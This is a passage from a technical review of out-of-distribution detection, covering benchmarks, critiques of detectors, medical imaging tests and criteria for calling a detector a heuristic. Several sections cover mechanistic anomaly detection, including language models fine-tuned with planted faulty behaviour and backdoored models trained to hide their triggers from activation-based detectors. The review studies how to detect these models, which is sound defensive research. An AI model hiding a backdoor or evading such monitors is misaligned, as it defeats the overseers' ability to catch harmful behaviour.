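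In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on OOD samples increased ODIN's wins over POD from 4 to 8 of the 16 pairs. With a tenth of the training data, the Mahalanobis score then beat ODIN on 6 pairs instead of 3. These changes are as large as many of the differences papers cite as evidence for a new method.

The definition of OOD also affects the ranking. In their full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes to the ID data. A detector must then accept an unusual picture of a dog but reject an animal outside those classes. The near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability falls from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which groups the classes into a hierarchy during training, falls from 0.729 to 0.662 and so ranks above the maximum softmax probability.

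Someone who wants to flag images from a new scanner would count accepting these altered images as a failure, so neither test ranks methods correctly for every use. Papers differ widely in such choices. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent set-up.

### Whether classifier-based detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better benchmarks or scores would not solve the underlying problem, which is that detectors do not test whether an input came from a different distribution. Detectors that use logits test whether the classifier is unsure which class to assign, and those that use distances between features test whether the features are unusual. Training a classifier also does not reward learning features that would show whether an input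 came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting dogs.

To measure how well a network's features distinguish ID from OOD inputs, one study trained a linear classifier on features from both. The study calls this classifier an oracle, because a real detector has no OOD examples, and treats the gap between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. On four ImageNet networks, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes that do not appear in ImageNet. The unavoidable error may be smaller than the study estimates, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

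Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, then computed the Mahalanobis score using only as many of them as gave the best result. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the choice did not transfer between datasets. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals.

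Logit-based scores fail differently. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is appropriately low. These images are ID, but logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident on striped textures as on ID images, and detection was close to chance.

Li and colleagues also show that fitting the ID data better can make detection worse. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0,1) and OOD inputs from N(2,1). The density of the correct ID model ranks inputs by how close they are to zero, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model whose mean is far below zero fits the ID data badly, but it ranks smaller numbers above larger ones, as the likelihood ratio does, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. They found the same effect with a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features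 on ImageNet. As they moved the model's covariance from its best estimate towards the identity matrix, the model fitted the ID data less well but detected OOD inputs steadily better.

They find that the usual remedies do not solve the problem. In one experiment they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most unfamiliar classes but reduced its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%. For a user who needs the classifier to work in new conditions, this loss of accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

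The argument refutes any claim that confidence or feature distance measures OOD status by definition. It is a weaker argument against using these scores, because a score can measure something else and still be a useful indicator. On the largest network that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a vast collection of internet images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was only a little over 5%. The features therefore contained most of the information needed to separate the two datasets, even though the network had not been trained to do so. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but point out that the available scores still perform much worse than the oracle.

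Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and they attribute the difficulty to current methods rather than to OOD detection itself. But the theorems on what any detector can achieve also apply to the recommended methods, so estimating the right quantity does not make up for not knowing the out-distribution. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they discuss the extra class, noting that a self-driving car encounters different OOD inputs each time.

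They also assume, in their experiments with ambiguous images, that the detector's only task is to identify the source of an input. A system that may abstain can be right to withhold a prediction about a photograph with several plausible labels, as the optimal rule of Narasimhan and colleagues implies. The low AUROC on such images is a serious fault in a detector of new classes, but a smaller one in a system meant to avoid wrong predictions.

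## Trials on language models and medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers of everyday photographs. Detectors might be more useful for language models whose answers nobody can fully check, and for medical classifiers that receive unfamiliar scans. Researchers in both areas have tried many of the same scores, including the Mahalanobis score.

### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

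OOD detectors flag unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even when both the input and the output look ordinary. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches AI safety theory, introduced the problem in 2022.

The main example in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is a model that predicts security camera images of a diamond in a vault. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a fake, the predicted images may be identical, but for a different reason. ARC wants to identify the normal reason on trusted examples and test whether it also explains each new prediction.

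Let f(x) be some property of the model's output, and let E[f] be its average over trusted inputs. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on trusted inputs. Suppose f is the sum of two internal quantities, a and b, and on trusted inputs a varies from 0 to 10 while b stays at 0. Then an f(x*) of 7 is normal if a is 7 and b is 0, but anomalous if a is 0 and b is 7.

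Real networks rarely divide up so neatly, so ARC needs a general definition of an explanation. It doesn't expect to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so it has tried to formalise heuristic arguments, a weaker kind of reasoning that new information can overturn. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying a network's behaviour with mathematical rather than natural-language explanations. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, a summary of the field, the current target is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as running it on sampled inputs would.

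Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, propose to make progress without such a definition. A researcher starts with a network, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour counts as normal, and a set of unlabelled, untrusted inputs. Researchers would build a series of harder test tasks and look for detectors that do well on all of them. Jenner and colleagues see this as complementing ARC's work, since any algorithm from the theory will need baselines to beat. They acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, so each task depends on an intuitive judgement about which reasons for the network's behaviour count as different.

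### Alice, Bob and a change of names

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, built one such set of tasks. Its researchers fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a detector can't rely on errors alone.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained a small classifier on each layer's activations to predict the model's answer. It fitted a Gaussian to the classifiers' outputs on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice". EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for this method, but a detector could have succeeded by checking whether the word "Alice" was missing.

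Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, therefore used sixteen names for each character. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts contained twelve others. With the new names, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, improved only on modular addition and often did much worse on other tasks.

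Both groups of test questions are harder than the trusted ones and contain new names, so all of them are OOD in the usual sense. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar prompt would also flag Alice's correct answers. A successful detector has to ignore the change in difficulty and respond to the change in how the model answers.

Johnston and colleagues tried three main kinds of features. The first is raw activations. The other two involve attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Attribution estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each head's activation were replaced by its average. Probe shift estimates how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a small classifier that predicts the model's answer. Attribution and probe shift are closer to ARC's idea of a reason, because they measure effects on answers as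 well as the state of the network.

The table shows average AUROCs. The local outlier factor compares the density of the trusted data around an input with the density around its neighbours.

| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
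| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Attribution features performed slightly better than raw activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. The small lead on Mistral is doubtful, because in EleutherAI's earlier report on that model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.871 with activations and 0.805 with attribution. Combining the two kinds of features did not help much either.

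Attribution worked much better than activations on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Mistral's activations gave an AUROC of 0.513 with the local outlier factor, close to chance, while attribution gave 0.957. To use this advantage, a developer would need to know in advance which tasks favor attribution.

Some detectors were also given the unlabelled test questions, which contain information about the anomalies. The best of these uses directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones, and reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A ratio of two Gaussian densities, one fitted to the trusted data and one to the test data, reached only 0.828 on Mistral. This ratio has the form of the optimal score, but it also responds to the difference between easy and hard questions, and there were few examples for estimating the densities.

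### The collapse on Llama

Averaging over tasks hides most of the variation in the results, so the next table gives each task's mean AUROC across detectors and the highest AUROC any detector reached.

| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
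| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Natural language inference | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

On Llama, the detectors did well on arithmetic but were close to chance on everything else. This was partly because Llama had not learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, inference or science questions, so there was little to detect. Another problem with the science questions was that over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones.

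Neither explanation accounts for all the failures. Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob on city populations and sentiment, but the detectors' mean AUROCs on those tasks were still 0.494 and 0.528. The correct answers changed just as extremely on city populations, yet the detectors did well on that task with Mistral. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work lower priority.

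### Distance between groups

What did predict success was how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob lay. EleutherAI measured this separation at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ),

where the two μ's are the mean activations for each character on the test questions, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations for both. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are equally large, the difference between their means accounts for a quarter of S as a share of the total variance. An S of 0.1 is therefore only 2.5% of the variance, so a fairly small shift was usually enough.

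The separation explains performance without assuming Gaussian features or referring to the model's reasons for its answers. It also fits an odd result from Johnston and colleagues, who report that Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet detectors told Alice's prompts from Bob's with a mean AUROC of 0.878. The detectors presumably picked up a difference in how the network represents the two sets of names, rather than a difference in how it answers.

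Because S requires labelled examples of Bob, a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI tried substituting the total variance of the model's logits, which needs no labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in S.

A more flexible density model did not improve detection. EleutherAI passed Llama's activations through a flow, the same type of model as Glow, and used the density of the output as the score. The average AUROC was 0.581. Mahalanobis distance on the transformed activations reached 0.737, almost the same as on the raw ones. The density result is not a fair test of density models, because the flow was trained on activations from the original Llama, not on the fine-tuned model's activations for the trusted prompts. The close match between the Mahalanobis results would be expected if the flow were almost linear over these prompts, since an invertible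 linear map leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged.

More recent results for a different kind of attribution are more encouraging. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how well a set of trusted examples explains a model's output, and flag the output if the examples explain it badly. They tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. Its average defence rating across seven attacks and four image datasets was 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. They also report clear improvements on language models, including some trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that inspect activations.

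Researchers planted the anomalies in both the backdoor tasks and the tasks using Bob's rule, so they know the right answers. Jenner and colleagues worry that every task with known answers may be a poor substitute for the real problem. For example, a backdoored model has already behaved badly during training, whereas the model they fear would first do so in use. They suggest testing on many different tasks and making them artificially harder. This reduces the risk of tuning to one trigger, but the anomalies would still be planted.

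### The invisible gorilla effect

Medical images allow tests with anomalies that researchers did not insert. Dermatologists, for instance, sometimes draw on the skin near a lesion or place a colour chart beside it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on skin images without these marks or charts and treated images with them as OOD. They tested 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations.

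Anthony and colleagues found that ink and charts were usually easier to detect when their colour was close to that of the lesions the classifier had to examine, although one would expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles the training images. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

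Red ink might differ from black ink in other ways, such as where doctors draw it. To check this, the researchers recoloured the charts while keeping their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour itself therefore affects detection, though the effect is small for charts.

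A test on chest X-rays varied the images used to train the classifier. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and the OOD images had a small square added at a random position. Detection by the Mahalanobis score fell by an average of 6.3% as the square went from bright to dark. When the researchers trained new classifiers on X-rays with the heart darkened, detection instead fell by 4.3% as the square went from dark to bright. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across datasets, because the squares were the same and only the training images had changed.

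Detectors based on features from the network's hidden layers lost the most AUROC on the skin images, an average of 7.1 points when the colour was unlike a lesion. Confidence-based detectors, which use the classifier's outputs or last hidden layer, lost 1.5 points, but they did not always have the higher AUROC. For charts in colours unlike a lesion, their median AUROC was 0.570, compared with 0.848 for the feature-based group. For ink in such colours, their median was higher, at 0.724 compared with 0.639.

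Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes shift the features in directions where the training features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions little weight. A shift of 6 units adds 144 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 4 in a direction with a standard deviation of 3. In the skin classifier, the directions most sensitive to ink colour did tend to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

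If this is right, the score would overlook a shift along a high-variance direction even if the features were perfectly Gaussian, because the ID density changes little there. But the low weight on such directions can't be the whole explanation. Nearest-neighbour distance weights all directions equally, and it still lost more than 15 points on ink. On photographs of metal nuts, with only 16 OOD images, its AUROC fell from 0.710 to 0.369, while the Mahalanobis score's fell from 0.698 to 0.583. A shift along a high-variance direction may bring the features close to those of some other training image.

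Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors. The researchers chose these directions using charts and tested their removal on ink, so the improvement carried over to a new object. This method requires OOD examples labelled by colour. Randomly varying the colours of the training images requires no such examples, but it helped some detectors and harmed others.

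The size of the effect depends on which layer supplies the features, and at some layers the Mahalanobis score detected red ink less well than other colours. The main results use each detector's best configuration, which a hospital couldn't identify without OOD images. The missed objects matter clinically, because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9.

### Unfamiliar diseases on pathology slides

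Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real diseases as OOD inputs in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*. Their data were over 14,700 tissue slides from five public collections. In the main test, slides of the two most common types of lung cancer were ID, and slides of cancers from other organs were OOD.

The ZIO detector uses a large model already trained on pathology images and text. For each ID class, it averages the model's representations of the class name and a single example slide. A new slide's score is its highest cosine similarity to any of these averages. ZIO is based on the intuition that words and images carry complementary information, and is not derived from a statistical model.

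The table compares it with standard detectors for pancreatic cancer and for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The first two columns of results use one feature vector for the whole slide, and the last two use vectors for small patches of the slide.

| Detector | Pancreas, whole slide | Brain, whole slide | Pancreas, patches | Brain, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.644 | 0.697 |
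| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.809 | 0.784 | 0.493 | 0.588 |
| ViM | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.721 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.618 | 0.738 |
| One example slide per class | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.939 |
| ZIO | 0.966 | 0.989 | 0.965 | 0.994 |

The Mahalanobis score was the best of the standard detectors here on whole slides, but with patches it did worse than the softmax baseline for pancreatic cancer. The ranking therefore depends on the features, as it did on the image benchmarks.

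Much of ZIO's advantage may come from leaving out an extra network. Kahya and colleagues attribute its lead to its method, since all the detectors start from the same representations. But the standard detectors work on a ResNet-18 that the researchers trained on top of those representations, an unusual use of a network designed for images. ZIO skips this step, as does the version that uses only one example slide per class, which also beats the standard detectors in every column.

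Unfamiliar conditions within the lung were harder for the standard detectors to identify. When the OOD inputs were benign conditions that resemble cancer, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.744 and ZIO had 0.973. For rare lung cancers, the AUROCs were 0.797 and 0.870, respectively. Outlier exposure, trained with slides of kidney cancer as OOD examples, reached 0.818 on the benign conditions but only 0.694 on the rare cancers.

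A test with different stains also showed the risk of choosing a score from one comparison. Using only the class names, the detector separated lung slides with the standard stain from slides with a protein-specific stain with an AUROC of 0.9996. But its AUROC was only 0.147 when slides with the protein-specific stain were ID and brain slides with the standard stain were OOD. Using one example slide per class raised the AUROC in this second comparison to 0.9997.

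These are natural anomalies, but the researchers chose which diseases to include and how many slides of each. A hospital would see far fewer anomalous slides. On one collection of breast cancer slides, ZIO had an FPR95 of 22.6%. If 50 of a laboratory's 10,000 slides were OOD and equally hard to detect, ZIO would catch about 39 of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

Archived data can't show whether pathologists would keep checking the flagged slides. Neither medical study followed a detector in routine use, and published results from deployed systems seem to be rare. In a trial of routine use, researchers would also need experts to review a sample of the unflagged slides to find OOD inputs that the detector accepted.

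## Criteria for treating a statistical model as a heuristic

On pathology slides, the Mahalanobis score was the best standard detector with one set of features and fell below the softmax baseline with another, although its Gaussian derivation was the same for both. A detector like this is a heuristic if its derivation has failed so badly that only observed success supports its use. At least six tests could decide when that has happened. They label a detector a heuristic if

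- its assumptions are false (the truth test),
- its assumptions fail a diagnostic check by a margin that matters (the fit test),
- its performance doesn't change as the theory predicts when someone repairs or breaks an assumption (the intervention test),
- it names no out-distribution for which it is optimal (the target test),
- its error bounds do not survive the violations that occur in use (the robustness test), or
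- nobody has shown that it is adequate for its purpose (the adequacy test).

### Assumptions that are false

The argument for the truth test is that a derivation whose assumptions are false proves nothing about the detector. The statistician Mark van der Laan is similarly strict about statistical models in general. According to Amstat News (2015), he calls George Box's saying that all models are wrong but some are useful "complete nonsense", because statisticians use it to excuse assumptions they know to be unrealistic. He gives the example of a spacecraft, where simplifying assumptions would kill the astronauts.

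Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, illustrates his saying that all models are wrong but some are useful with the ideal gas law, PV = RT. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Spacecraft engineers also use approximations, such as Newton's law of gravity, and they protect astronauts by knowing how large the resulting errors are.

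Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, add that an analyst with enough data could reject any model now used in the social sciences. Suppose a model implies that a feature is positive for half of all images, and the true share is 50.5%. In a sample of 1,000 images, the model is off by about 0.3 standard errors, so it will usually pass. In a sample of a million, it is off by about 10 standard errors and will fail. The model is equally good in both cases, so whether it passes a test of its truth depends in practice on the amount of data.

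The test can also be too lenient. Le Lan and Dinh proved that even a perfect density model can rank anomalies above normal inputs, so a detector based on one may be useless even though it relies on no false assumption about the ID data.

### Misfit that matters

A model can pass the fit test with false assumptions, as long as they are not false enough to cause trouble. Gelman and Shalizi argue that a model only needs to resemble the source of the data closely enough, in the respects that matter, for conclusions drawn from it to be reliable. In *Comment*, Gelman (2007) likewise accepts from the start that his model is wrong and checks how it differs from the data.

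Gelman and Shalizi mainly recommend checking a fitted model by simulating data from it and comparing them with the real data. Müller and Hein similarly simulated features from their fitted Gaussians and found that the norms of the real features varied much more than those of the simulated ones.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their work on American elections. They first modeled income as having the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data showed that the voting gap between rich and poor was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut, so they gave each state its own slope. The misfit mattered partly because it followed a pattern, while they had modeled the errors as random noise. The differences in covariance that Linderman and colleagues found between ImageNet classes also followed a pattern, since the classes differed largely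 in overall scale.

Box gives a formula for how much a misfit matters. Let β measure the departure from an assumption, with β₀ its value when the assumption holds. The resulting error in some quantity of interest is approximately

error ≈ (β − β₀)·γ,

where γ is the rate at which that quantity changes with β. A large departure is harmless if γ is small, and a small departure is dangerous if γ is large.

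The Mahalanobis score shows how much γ can vary. Suppose a developer uses the Gaussian model to set a threshold that should flag 5% of ID inputs, but one class has 10% more variance in every direction than the model assumes. If we ignore the other classes, the detector flags about 8% of this class with 10 features and about 70% with 1,024 features. If the developer sets the threshold on held-out ID data instead, the same misfit does little harm to the overall false-alarm rate, which stays near 5%, although this class still receives more than its share of the false alarms.

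One difficulty with the fit test is choosing the margin. The Mahalanobis score worked comparatively well on the best-fitting network that Müller and Hein measured, even though its class variances typically differed from the shared variance by more than the 10% in the example. Differences in separate directions can partly cancel out.

The check may also miss a misfit that seriously affects the results. For example, Box warns that departures from normality too small for a diagnostic check to reveal can seriously invalidate the results of Bartlett's test, which compares the variances of several groups. In OOD detection, the developer's checks use ID data, but the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses depends on the out-distribution. Even with exactly Gaussian features, a Mahalanobis detector would accept any OOD input whose features lie close to a class mean.

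Passing a check is good evidence for a model only if a seriously wrong model would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi take this idea, called severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Lee and colleagues' plot of ten separate clusters was not a severe test of whether features are Gaussian. Comparing the norms of real and simulated features was a more severe test, and SwinV2-B's features failed it.

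### Changing an assumption

A detector can pass the fit test and still succeed for a reason unrelated to its model. The intervention test addresses this by changing an assumption and checking whether performance changes as the theory predicts.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) shows why such a test is needed. It criticises machine learning papers for often presenting speculation as explanation. Its main example is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations during training. The paper that introduced the technique attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations during training, but did not specify how to measure these changes. Other papers repeated this explanation as fact before later work suggested it may be wrong. An experimenter could test it by adding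 such changes to a network with batch normalisation and checking whether the benefits disappear.

The intervention test depends on what change the theory predicts. Morteza and Li call the Mahalanobis score sub-optimal because, unlike their GEM score, it is not aligned with the density of the Gaussian mixture. GEM did no better, but this is not evidence for or against the Gaussian model, because the two scores are nearly the same however the features are distributed.

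In practice, a repair rarely changes only one thing. For example, scaling features to unit length made them fit the Gaussian model better, but it also removed the feature norm, which had distorted the score for a reason other than poor Gaussian fit.

Correcting a fault in a model can make its performance worse. Parker (2020) points out in *Model Evaluation* that a model may succeed because its errors compensate for one another. If a lake model overestimates both the inflow and the outflow by the same amount, correcting only the inflow makes its prediction of the water level worse. Similarly, giving each class its own covariance matrix removes a false assumption from the Mahalanobis score but adds estimation errors, which can outweigh the benefit. A failed intervention therefore counts against a theory only if the experimenter has allowed for such side effects.

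Lipton and Steinhardt themselves say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. They mention robustness checks and close study of individual errors as other ways to understand one.

### Naming an out-distribution

The target test follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the best score depends on the out-distribution, so a derivation that doesn't mention one leaves out half of the problem. Box makes a similar point about statisticians who replace the ordinary average with an estimate that gives less weight to extreme values. They must believe that real data have heavy tails or outliers, and he thinks they should state this belief so that others can compare it with reality. A developer who ranks inputs by density likewise implicitly assumes that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed.

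However, a developer can easily pass the target test by choosing an out-distribution after choosing the score. Zhang and Wischik constructed an out-distribution for the entropy of a classifier's predictions without knowing what that distribution looked like. Even a random number is an optimal score if OOD inputs follow the same distribution as ID inputs, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 everywhere and no score can do better than chance.

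A derivation found afterwards can still be useful. Box gives the example of exponential smoothing, a forecasting method that corrects each forecast by a fixed fraction of its error. If that fraction is 0.3 and a business forecasts sales of 100 but sells 120, its next forecast is 106. Businesses adopted the method in the 1950s because it worked, and statisticians realised only later that it is optimal for data from a certain family of time-series models. Analysts can check whether past sales fit that family. By contrast, an out-distribution constructed from the score itself is an assumption about OOD inputs, which a developer can't check without having some of those inputs. The target test is therefore useful only if the developer names the out-distribution before testing and gives a reason to expect inputs from it.

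The test is also inappropriate for some tasks. Zhang and Wischik distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, which looks for inputs unusual under the ID distribution, whatever their source. They consider low density a reasonable criterion for outlier detection. A bank that wants to review its most unusual transactions doesn't need to name an out-distribution, although its choice of variables affects which transactions count as unusual.

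### Bounds that survive violations

Someone who relies on an error bound cares more about whether it still holds approximately when its assumptions fail than about whether those assumptions hold. Box calls a procedure robust if its answers are insensitive to the kinds of departure from ideal assumptions that occur in practice. He cites a published analysis that overstated its t values, which measure statistical significance, by about a factor of ten because it ignored correlation between successive observations.

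The false-alarm guarantee of a conformal detector degrades more gradually. If the distribution of ID inputs drifts after calibration, the false-alarm rate exceeds its limit by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same region. Suppose the ID inputs come from N(0,1), the score is −|x|, and the detector is set to flag 5% of ID inputs. If the standard deviation later rises to 1.2, the distance is about 0.09, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed about 14%. The actual rate is about 10%.

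A detector that scores inputs at random keeps its 5% false-alarm rate however much the inputs drift, so the robustness test ranks this useless detector above one that responds to its inputs. Also requiring a bound on missed OOD inputs would rule out the random detector, but that bound would need assumptions about the out-distribution, which the developer usually can't check. The robustness test also gives the same result for every detector without a bound, whether it works well or badly.

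### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a purpose, not by whether it is true. She distinguishes success on a single occasion from reliability in a type of use, where the user is very likely to achieve the purpose each time. A type of use includes the users, their methods and their circumstances. For example, a storm surge model might be adequate for forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who use it to predict whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels at certain places over 48 hours in today's climate.

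A hospital might want to catch at least 90% of the scans that come from unfamiliar scanners. Whether it succeeds depends on the threshold, the mix of patients and the staff who review flagged scans, as well as on the detector's score. Even a detector with an excellent AUROC is inadequate if it raises so many false alarms that staff stop looking at them.

The argument for the adequacy test is that it addresses what the user needs to know, and the user can sometimes run it directly. If a detector catches all of 29 randomly chosen scans from unfamiliar scanners, the hospital can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such scans. For the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, it would have to catch all of 299. If one scan in a thousand comes from an unfamiliar scanner, staff would have to check the source of about 29,000 scans to find 29 such scans, or 299,000 to find 299.

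When direct testing is impractical, Parker suggests testing the model in other situations and allowing for the differences. For example, scientists test models of how radioactive material would spread after an accident by using other materials in other places. Success on flat land is weaker evidence that the model would work for a reactor surrounded by hills. For a hospital, OOD benchmarks are indirect tests of this kind, but photographs of apples differ from medical scans in more ways than one landscape differs from another.

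Parker considers the objection that her view demands too much, because it is often unclear whether a model is adequate. She replies that an evaluator can turn to a related purpose that is easier to achieve. For example, a hospital that can't show its detector catches every kind of unfamiliar disease might still show that it catches scans from the three scanner models it plans to buy.

Using an example from microbiome research, Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating data when one group generates the data and another uses them. Developers who publish a detector for anyone to download face a similar problem, because they don't know their users' purposes and so can't show that the detector is adequate for those purposes.

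The adequacy test also changes what "heuristic" means. With a long enough record of success in one type of use, ASH would pass even if nobody could explain why it works. Its use would still rest on observed success, so it would still be a heuristic in the usual sense. Parker thinks that reliability across a broad type of use probably comes from some property of the model rather than luck. That is a reason to trust such a detector, but it doesn't identify the property or show when the detector would stop being reliable.

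### Five detectors under the six tests

In the table, "yes" means the detector is a heuristic by that test. The adequacy row is for a hospital that wants to catch 90% of scans from unfamiliar scanners. The energy score is the version without fine-tuning on OOD data, and the first three rows use the derivation that Xu and colleagues later supplied for ASH.

| Test | Mahalanobis, original features | Mahalanobis, unit-length features | Energy score | Conformal detector with a random score | ASH |
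|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Fit | depends on the network | less often | unclear | no | yes |
| Intervention | mixed | mixed | yes | no | yes |
| Target | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robustness | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adequacy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All four detectors that people use fail the truth test, and only the useless one passes. The robustness test has the same results, but the four fail it because they have no error bound.

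In the target row, the verdicts for the Mahalanobis and energy scores depend on how strictly one applies the test. Both would come closer to passing if an implicit uniform out-distribution counted, but nobody has given a reason to expect OOD inputs to be uniformly distributed.

All five fail the adequacy test. The detector with a random score is certainly inadequate, because it would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar scans. The other four might be adequate, but nobody has shown that they are adequate for this purpose.

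Only the fit and intervention tests distinguish the Mahalanobis score from ASH. The Gaussian model fits the features of some networks well, and scaling them to unit length usually improved both the fit and detection, as the theory predicts. But the intervention result is mixed, because scaling also removes differences in norm, and Janiak and colleagues sometimes improved detection by exaggerating them. With ASH, the condition in the later derivation usually failed, and performance did not depend on whether it held.

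A suitable check of the energy score's fit would be to draw images from the density it defines and compare them with the training images. The intervention test gives a clearer result because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the score but not the training loss.

A developer can also combine two of these detectors by calculating conformal p-values from the Mahalanobis score. There is then a proof that the combined detector flags at most 5% of ID inputs, but the claim that it catches unfamiliar scans has no more support than the Mahalanobis score already had. The label "heuristic" therefore applies more accurately to a particular claim about a detector than to the whole detector.

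### Whether the label matters if the detector works

One view is that only performance matters. Box says that the only question of interest about a model is whether it is illuminating and useful, and Gelman and Shalizi accept that a statistical method can be useful even if its philosophical justification is wrong. Exponential smoothing forecasted just as well before anyone found a model for which it was optimal. If a factory's detector has caught 990 of 1,000 blurred images from the same cameras, the factory has good reason to keep using it for blurred images, even if no one can explain why it works.

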